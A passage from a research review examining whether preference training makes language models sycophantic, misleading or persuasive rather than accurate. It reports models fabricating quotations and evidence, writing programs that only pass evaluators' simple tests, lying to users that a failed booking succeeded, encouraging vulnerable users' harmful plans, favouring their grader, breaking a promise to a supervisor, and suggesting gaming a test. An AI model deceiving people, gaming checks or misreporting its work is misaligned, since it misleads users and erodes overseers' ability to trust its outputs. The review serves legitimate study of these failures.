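Raters who prefer agreeing answers may be right to do so, because users are often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. They applied this to three sets of human comparisons. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

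| User's claim | Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is fairly small, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in other ways, for example because Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

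A model could learn to agree too readily even from data in which most of the rewarded agreement is justified, much as the small model in the arithmetic experiment learned to follow wrong hints after training on hints that were often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the human comparisons.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a language model as the judge. Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, which the researchers had chosen because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". After 1,000 steps, models trained to follow these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for models trained to do the opposite. The gap was only 0.3 points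 after ten steps and grew throughout training. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Grading instructions can therefore introduce pressure towards sycophancy, but the experiment doesn't measure how common this is in practice.

The grader has a category for answers that leave out a relevant concern, and it scores these answers as more agreeable than neutral ones. The main results combine this category with open agreement, so we can't tell from them whether omissions increased.

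### Accepting the user's framing

A model can also accept an assumption that the user implies but never states. In one question from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a longboarder who has fallen several times and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A human reply explains that fear is useful, while GPT-4o offers strategies for building confidence. Those strategies might all be sound, but the answer doesn't address whether the longboarder should want to be fearless.

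One study compared eight models with human advice on 3,027 personal questions. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. They offered emotional validation in 76% of answers and used indirect language in 87%, while people did so in 22% and 20%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, matching the majority of three annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure. Its labels are therefore better supported than o3-mini's labels for paltering. But the study did not include base models, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from preference training.

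The researchers also compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 personal questions from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Raters therefore seem to have rewarded a gentle tone without directly rewarding answers that accepted bad assumptions. Alternatively, both answers in most pairs may have accepted the framing, so raters could rarely choose one that challenged it. Preference training would then have little effect on framing, whatever the raters wanted.

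Raters may not penalize an omission even when the situation concerns them personally. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read a response to a made-up conflict, and 800 others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, but participants rated them about 9% higher in quality. They also called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one.

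The omission may not explain the higher ratings, because the sycophantic responses also told people they were in the right. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, so the difference in ratings reflects approval versus criticism as well as the omission. A fairer test of the omission would give both groups the same verdict and vary only whether the answer discussed the other person.

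### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

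The problem got through testing because the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

A user who gives a thumbs-up usually sees one answer to one question. They may enjoy the encouragement without knowing that the model encourages nearly everyone, a pattern that someone comparing answers to many users could spot. This could explain why the ratings failed to catch the problem, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the new reward and kept the other changes. The incident is good evidence that users can approve of a model with a serious fault, but weaker evidence of how much of the fault the ratings caused.

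### Can model judges see what is missing?

Most of these results depend on model judges, which may miss the same omissions that human raters miss. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) used news previews, some of which misled readers by leaving something out, to test models that read both images and text. Standard models often accepted the misleading previews as fair. Reasoning models caught more of them but also wrongly flagged more fair previews.

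False alarms could affect the paltering figures, because the judge, o3-mini, is a reasoning model. False alarms at the same rate before and after training wouldn't explain the increase. But if an enthusiastic tone makes o3-mini more likely to flag paltering, a change in tone alone would raise the figures.

Developers can also instruct a judge to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI-written clinical notes against transcripts. Its developers told it not to flag information that was in the transcript but missing from the note. A model trained to satisfy this judge would not be penalized for leaving out a patient's drug allergy, but each sentence it added could contain an error that the judge might catch.

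### A test that would isolate emphasis

None of these studies isolates the effect of preference training on choice of emphasis. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training, but false claims increased along with omissions. Giannouris and colleagues held the facts fixed but did not train the models.

A sound test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could start with 20 true facts about each of several hundred treatments and have specialists rank the facts by importance for a described patient. A base model would then write pairs of 80-word summaries, which are too short to include all 20 facts. The researchers would remove any summary with a false statement, so raters would choose only between summaries that select and present true facts differently.

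Two groups would rate the same pairs of summaries, but only one group would also see the ranked facts. The researchers would then train one copy of the model on each group's choices and stop both at the same KL distance from the base model. They would train a third copy on random choices to identify changes that don't depend on the raters. The models would then summarize new treatments, and people would match each sentence to the facts it expressed, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely on a model judge to notice what is missing. Other readers would use the summaries to decide for or against each treatment, and the researchers could compare their decisions with those of readers who had seen all 20 facts.

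If the comparison claim is right, the copy trained by the less informed group should drop more of the important facts, mention more of them late, or describe them in more slanted language. If the two groups' copies move equally far from the specialists' ranking and the third copy does not, the likely cause is something both groups reward, such as a reassuring tone. If all three move equally far, the raters are probably not the cause.

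## Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Raters overlook many errors, especially in confident text, and preference training could make this worse by favouring the wrong answers that people fail to catch. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks with known solutions.

### Judging the same model before and after training

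In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One answer was right, and the other was the wrong answer that had tempted the most readers. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on examples of such arguments, then trained it further with PPO. In the programming task, a coding model of similar size wrote Python solutions to difficult problems.

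Wen and colleagues trained the model on an automatic score, then measured correctness and human verdicts separately. For the reading task, they tried scores from a reward model trained on people's verdicts about arguments of this kind and from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the score was 1 if the program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators write. This score correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

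The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who could read the full story and had three minutes per answer, and 10 student programmers, who could run the code and had ten minutes. Wen and colleagues had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

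Correctness barely changed after training, but the evaluators' verdicts did:

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

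The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so its increases can't be explained by the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions.

An evaluator can err by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, and these figures show roughly how much each kind of error grew. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $F^+$ the share that are wrong but approved, and $F^-$ the share that are right but not approved. Then

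$$\text{approval} = c + F^+ - F^-, \qquad \text{error} = F^+ + F^-$$

If $c$ stays the same, the rise in $F^+$ is half the sum of the rises in approval and error. For programs that is 14.4 points, which is practically the whole increase in error. With the general reward model it is 8.4 points, slightly more than the whole increase. With the task-specific reward model, wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points, and evaluators also failed to approve about 5 points more of the right answers. In that setting, training made answers harder to judge in both directions. (Evaluators who said they were unsure counted as not approving.)

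The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model. The programming result has the weakest statistical support, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

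### How the answers misled people

Both versions of the model invented quotations from the text. Before training, these quotations were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the chosen answer, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented quotations more plausible. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up a passage with figures for the benefit to the British and American economies, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing.

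Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could easily find its bug. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic.

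The invented statistics are clearly persuasive cues, but the programs are harder to classify. Training made the programs more likely to pass simple tests, which raters can check. The evaluators' mistake was to treat a few passed tests as a sign that the whole program worked. This is more like teaching to the test than persuasion.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with correctness as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the number of wrong answers that evaluators approved increased far less than after the usual training. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Whether reinforcement learning misled people therefore depended on what it rewarded. But a developer who compared the two trained models by human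 approval would have picked the more misleading one.

A developer could not easily have caught the problem by examining the model's internal activity either. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to flag wrong programs. It did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

### The missing story

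The reading results have a serious weakness, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the experiment's code with the general reward model and, as in the original, the score rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model had already answered B 88.5% of the time.

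The reason was in the code, which cut the model's input to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no for 86 to 88% of them. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could not check whether a quotation was invented.

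Under these conditions, the model had little chance of learning to give correct answers, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so, so only the argument could improve. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the claim that Wen and colleagues had observed this in a standard training pipeline.

They then changed the set-up. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before giving its answer, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also ran a version with the first two changes but without the full story:

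| Set-up | Accuracy | Does the score rise while accuracy falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Newer model, reasoning first, story still missing | Little better than guessing | No |
| Newer model, reasoning first, full story | 49% → 72% | No, both rise |

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate realistic supervision, because a person in a hurry can't check a long text for every answer. They add that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that developers with less computing power than the largest labs may still face this problem. They still call the effect unintended, but grant that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

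### Weighing the critique and the reply

The evaluators' results give the reply some support. Even with the full story, people given three minutes were wrong about 41 to 43% of the time before reinforcement learning, compared with 50% for guessing. The critique also overstates its case when it says the paper never mentions that the story was missing. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. Still, few readers would have inferred from that table that the reward model could not check anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that later papers often cite the study as a natural example of misalignment.

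However, a reward model without the story is a much worse judge than a crowd of hurried readers. If each reader is right 57% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 readers is right about 92% of the time. A reward model might learn from such weak judgements if it could read the story, but without the story it can't connect them to the text. Moreover, the verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study with no time limit. The people in that study couldn't read the whole story, but according to Chandna and colleagues they had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

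The reply also explains only why the reward model lacked the story. The model being trained was denied most of the story too, which doesn't imitate any rater. Wen and colleagues defend that choice as a way to save computation. That may be why they made it, but it doesn't make the result more typical of pipelines that don't withhold the story.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but accuracy no longer fell in their second run, even though the story was still missing. The newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference. They answer that the original result is fragile whichever change removed it, and that seems right for the fall in accuracy. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people approved more answers while correctness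 stayed about the same. That could also have happened in the second run, where accuracy remained close to chance. Testing this would require people to judge the arguments from that run.

Higher accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49 to 72%, as in the third run, while the share of wrong answers that people approve rises from 45 to 65%. People would then be misled less often overall, approving a wrong answer in 18% of all cases instead of 23%, although the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

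The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### Was it the judge or the model that lacked information?

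The two sides differ mainly over what the judge could check, so their runs together come close to testing the comparison claim. On the same questions, training raised accuracy by 23 points when the reward model had the story and hardly at all when it didn't, as the claim predicts for a checkable quality.

But providing the full story both let the reward model check the answers and let the model being trained work them out. A model that lacks the information to work out the answer can't become more accurate, however good the reward model is. The instructions in the rerun also describe a system that marks which quotations match the story word for word, which would make checking even easier.

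Two more runs would separate these causes, one where only the reward model has the full story and one where only the model being trained has it. The second is closer to how people use language models, since a model often has more information about a subject than the person judging its answer. If accuracy still rose by about 20 points in that run, the reward model's inability to check answers would matter much less than the comparison claim suggests.

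Nobody has published that run, but in two newer experiments the model had what it needed and the judge was the weak point. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts that favoured the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

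Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. When approval rises and accuracy falls, $F^+ - F^-$ must increase, so the judge was making more mistakes in the model's favour. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth also fell steadily. This happened faster with an even weaker judge. That result supports the comparison claim more directly than the reading task does, because only the judge changed, while the problems and the model being trained stayed the same. Training with even a flawed judge improved the model's accuracy at first, before the model learned to exploit the judge, so the share of the change that is persuasion depends on when training stops.

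Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to criticize its own solutions to help the judge. With these critiques, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and peak accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the right answers served as the reward. The method worked only with a word limit. In early experiments without one, the critiques grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured long text.

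Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed the reward for truth. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor in trials from London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror started with a 10% probability of convicting, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. The prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

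This prosecutor had all the evidence in its input, so missing information can't explain its inventions. But it had to argue for conviction, whereas a model answering a question can always win approval by choosing the right answer. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so fabrication wasn't the only method the reward favoured. Not all the inventions were deliberate, either. Wei and colleagues showed the model its own invented claims, and later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognizing that the evidence didn't support them.

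### Feedback from users

Models can mislead users more selectively than they can mislead paid raters, because a conversation contains clues about the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Micah Carroll co-led this study and is also one of the three critics of the reading experiment.

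In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. This is close to Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides error messages, except that here the behaviour emerged from training. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies about bookings stopped. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

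In another setting, simulated users described a harmful plan, such as returning to drug use. Some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and gave it good ratings when it encouraged the plan. Even when these made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A test that averages over many users can therefore miss misleading behaviour that targets a few. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training.

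All the users were language models, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made their feedback exploitable. The study shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such weaknesses during training, but not how common they are among real users. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. The model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, such as the plausible quotations and simple passing programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

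### Models that side with their grader

None of these results requires a model to have any notion of who is judging it. A model that does represent its grader could adjust to what it expects the grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

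They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The documents for a second copy swapped the two preferences. If the model serves users, its style should follow the users' preference in both copies. The documents described what each party wanted but not how a model behaves, so the model had no described behavior to imitate. In other pairs of copies, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with EU law.

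On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party the documents set against it. This increase was clear in some tests but weak or uncertain in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the preference between them changed comparatively little during training.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

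| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the big change came from the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty.

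Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that had learned to cheat on its programming tests. Swapping the grader's preference changed the coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 in the version that cheated. The effect was smaller in Kimi K2.5, where it rose from 2 points to 15.

The main trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the fine-tuned copies did not always recall the documents' contents. The experiments also varied the grader's preferences but not its ability to check the work. To connect them with the comparison claim, researchers could write documents describing two graders with the same preferences but different access to the work. For example, one could run every test while the other reads only the model's summary. If later versions of a model misreported their results more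 often to the grader that reads only the summary, that would suggest they had learned to respond to limits on what a grader can check.

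## Do checkable qualities improve, and does easier checking help?

Summaries of short texts are among the easiest model outputs to check, because the rater can read the whole original. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. If preference training mostly changes what raters cannot check, it should have done little to improve the accuracy and completeness of these summaries.

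### Gains that raters could confirm

Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had favoured summaries that copied from the source and had often disagreed with the researchers. The later project also used much larger models, so better preparation was only one of several changes.

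After preference training, the smaller model wrote summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had learned only from written examples, the figure was 43%. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on how much important information they covered, whether the post supported their statements, and how easy they were to read. The preference-trained models scored higher on all three, with the biggest gain in coverage.

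In one post, a young man asks for tips before a date at the beach. The supervised model's 25-word summary mentioned that he was going there with a girl he had recently met and wanted to know what to bring and do. The preference-trained model's 28-word summary left out how recently they had met, but added that this was his first ever date, that it was the next day, that they would cycle there and that he was nervous. A rater can confirm all these details in the post.

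The preference-trained models' summaries were generally longer, which helps with coverage. Differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised version. The rest counts against the share claim unless smooth wording or some other unmeasured cue explains most of it. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, only 2 to 53% of the reward gain was independent of length. The 48-token limit on the summaries left them little room to grow, so length might have mattered more without it.

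The reward model had access to the post, so it could check some of the summary's content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also had raters improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits shortened the summary, those rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people, which suggests that the model was biased toward length even on a task where it could recognize substance.

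InstructGPT covered a much wider range of tasks. It obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. These are large gains in qualities that raters can check, but InstructGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, and GPT-3 had been through neither. The written examples used in fine-tuning could have produced the improvement on their own, so the comparison doesn't show what preference training contributed.

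Raters preferred InstructGPT to the largest supervised model about 73% of the time, but that overall preference doesn't show which qualities improved. The raters' instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Some abilities that are easy to check got worse. InstructGPT initially scored lower than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the preference stage greatly reduced these drops. The tests have answer keys, but questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6% of the prompts used for comparisons. Raters have few chances to reward a quality that seldom comes up in the answers they compare, even if it is easy to check.

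Later results are mixed as well. Standard PPO made Leng and colleagues' Llama model much more accurate at grade-school mathematics, but the models that Huang, Li and colleagues tested became less accurate on trivia over the whole of post-training. One possible reason is that mathematics answers show steps that a rater can follow and trivia answers don't.

### Where the gains peak

Stiennon and colleagues also optimized models increasingly strongly against an earlier reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

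*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this rise and fall by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for people's real judgement. Training maximized the score of a separate proxy reward model, and the gold model then graded the results. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality follows a simple curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as

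$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The slope of the curve, $a - b\log d - b$, reaches zero at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gain peaks at $b\,d^*$. At $e$ times that distance (about 7.4 times the KL divergence), the model is no better than before training.

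The curve is also quite flat near its peak. At half the peak distance, which takes only a quarter of the KL divergence, the model already has 85% of the largest possible gain in true quality, whatever the constants are. The proxy score continues to rise beyond that point, so a developer who stops early loses little true quality and avoids much of the change that only the proxy rewards.

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance from the base policy but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. It helped by limiting how far training went. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance.

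The curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic fit. However, small models and those held close to the base policy relied more on simple features such as length, which agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that DPO learned length first. Early gains can therefore be real even when length or another simple feature also changes a lot.

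In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. It held for different model sizes and levels of label noise.

True quality doesn't have to rise and then fall as a proxy is optimized. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers correctly, so selecting for a higher score never lowers quality. Wahi also describes theoretical work in which quality can decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour answers that optimization can reach.

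All the fitted curves use a single verdict, from a gold reward model or GPT-4, as the ground truth. If that judge gives higher scores to long or confident answers, some of the measured gain is a change in those cues. The curves show when a proxy stops being useful, but not how much of the gain is substance.

### How much of what raters reward is substance?

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict raters' choices, without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into simpler parts, on these differences. It learned 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair.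 A language model then read pairs in which a given feature was especially strong and described that feature in words.

The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length fixed:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Can a rater confirm its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Direct, on-topic answer | +36% | Yes |
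| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48% | Yes, as a matter of taste |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34% | Yes, if the question is whether it is relevant |
| Chatbot Arena | Refusal | −31% | Partly, since some refusals are right |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% | Yes for ease of reading, no for quality of content |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Uncertainty or deflection | −14% | Only by knowing the answer |
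| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8% | Only by knowing the answer |

Raters can check some of the features with the largest effects. Users know whether a chatbot answered their question, and they are the best judges of whether they find lists easier to read. Many of these preferences are therefore poor examples of persuasion, even though they concern form. But a checkable feature doesn't always make an answer better. In the Arena data, the refused requests were often toxic, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

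The features captured about 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. At least one active feature matched the rater's own explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The remaining third of the improvement could partly reflect accuracy, which this method would probably detect poorly because the software treats two answers that differ only in one date as nearly identical in meaning. The researchers had also removed most questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the results describe what raters reward where correctness is hardest to establish.

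The features that preference data can measure also depend on how developers produce the answers. If both answers in every pair are equally accurate, the data can't show whether raters value accuracy. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ within pairs "measurable preferences". They play the same role as the variance in the covariance result. In one dataset, the answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In another, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, and those differed more in content.

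The effects in the table can't be added up to give a share for substance. The researchers fitted each feature separately, with length as the only control, so correlated features receive credit for some of the same wins. Suppose accuracy and confident tone each add one point per standard deviation to an answer's score, and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of the score is then

$$1^2 + 1^2 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 1 = 3$$

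Accuracy alone predicts 75% of this variance, because it also picks up the effect of tone. If tone goes into the calculation first, accuracy adds only 25%. Accuracy and tone share half of the variance, and no calculation on the same data can assign that half to one or the other.

Correlations in the data can also lead a reward model to learn the wrong lesson from sound judgements. Raters in the Community Alignment data strongly rejected answers that emphasized sustainability, although three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, so the raters judged relevance correctly. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

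Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to avoid the overlap by changing one feature at a time. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, they rewrote an answer to exaggerate it, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been through the rewriting model. With the rest of the answer held roughly constant, the correlation between the cue and people's choices averaged −0.12, so people slightly disliked these cues. For a strong reward model, the average was +0.36.

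The reward models were trained on data in which some of the cues were slightly more common in the preferred answers. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices differed from most people's more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but much less often for lists. The model judges instead favored flattery, choosing the flattering version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

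If these results are typical, a trained model's answers can contain persuasive cues more often than its raters' preferences would justify, because the reward model overvalues those cues. But the rewrites exaggerated the cues. In one example, an answer about exercise praised the user's "insightful question", which most raters would recognize as flattery. A little flattery in an otherwise useful answer may still persuade people.

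*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found features in a reward model that are associated with human preference. GPT-4o read text that activated each feature and described some of the features as factual accuracy and technical competence. One such feature responds to calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning. It may respond just as strongly to a wrong calculation, so it is weak evidence that the reward model can recognize a correct one.

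### Giving the judge more help

Experiments that improve the judge avoid the problem of dividing credit among features. In the earlier example of accuracy and confident tone, suppose raters get help that raises the share of errors they notice from 20% to 60%. At $\beta = 1$, accuracy after training would be 83% instead of 69%, and tone's share of the change would fall from 57% to 34%. The comparison claim predicts a shift in this direction.

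In the rerun of the reading experiment, accuracy rose as expected when the reward model could read the full story, but the model being trained could then read it too. Critiques better isolate the effect of easier checking because they help only the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, critiques closed a little under half of the gap in peak accuracy between training with a weak judge and training on the correct answers, but only with a word limit.

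Help can also make human raters more accurate. The specialists in *DeepFact* judged claims much more accurately after seeing AI checkers' verdicts and evidence. But some of the gain may have come from greater suspicion instead of better judgement, because most of the hidden test claims were false and rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. A model trained on suspicious raters' verdicts might learn to make fewer claims, which would reduce errors but could also remove useful information.

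Automatic tests can replace the judge. When Wen and colleagues did this in a control run on programs, the resulting model misled people much less than one trained the usual way. But a test checks only what its writers thought to include. In an example from OpenAI, a user wanted a better classifier for abusive text and mentioned that the tests required only a high score. One model suggested changing the code to return a constant score, which would have passed the tests without training or evaluating anything.

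### Written criteria

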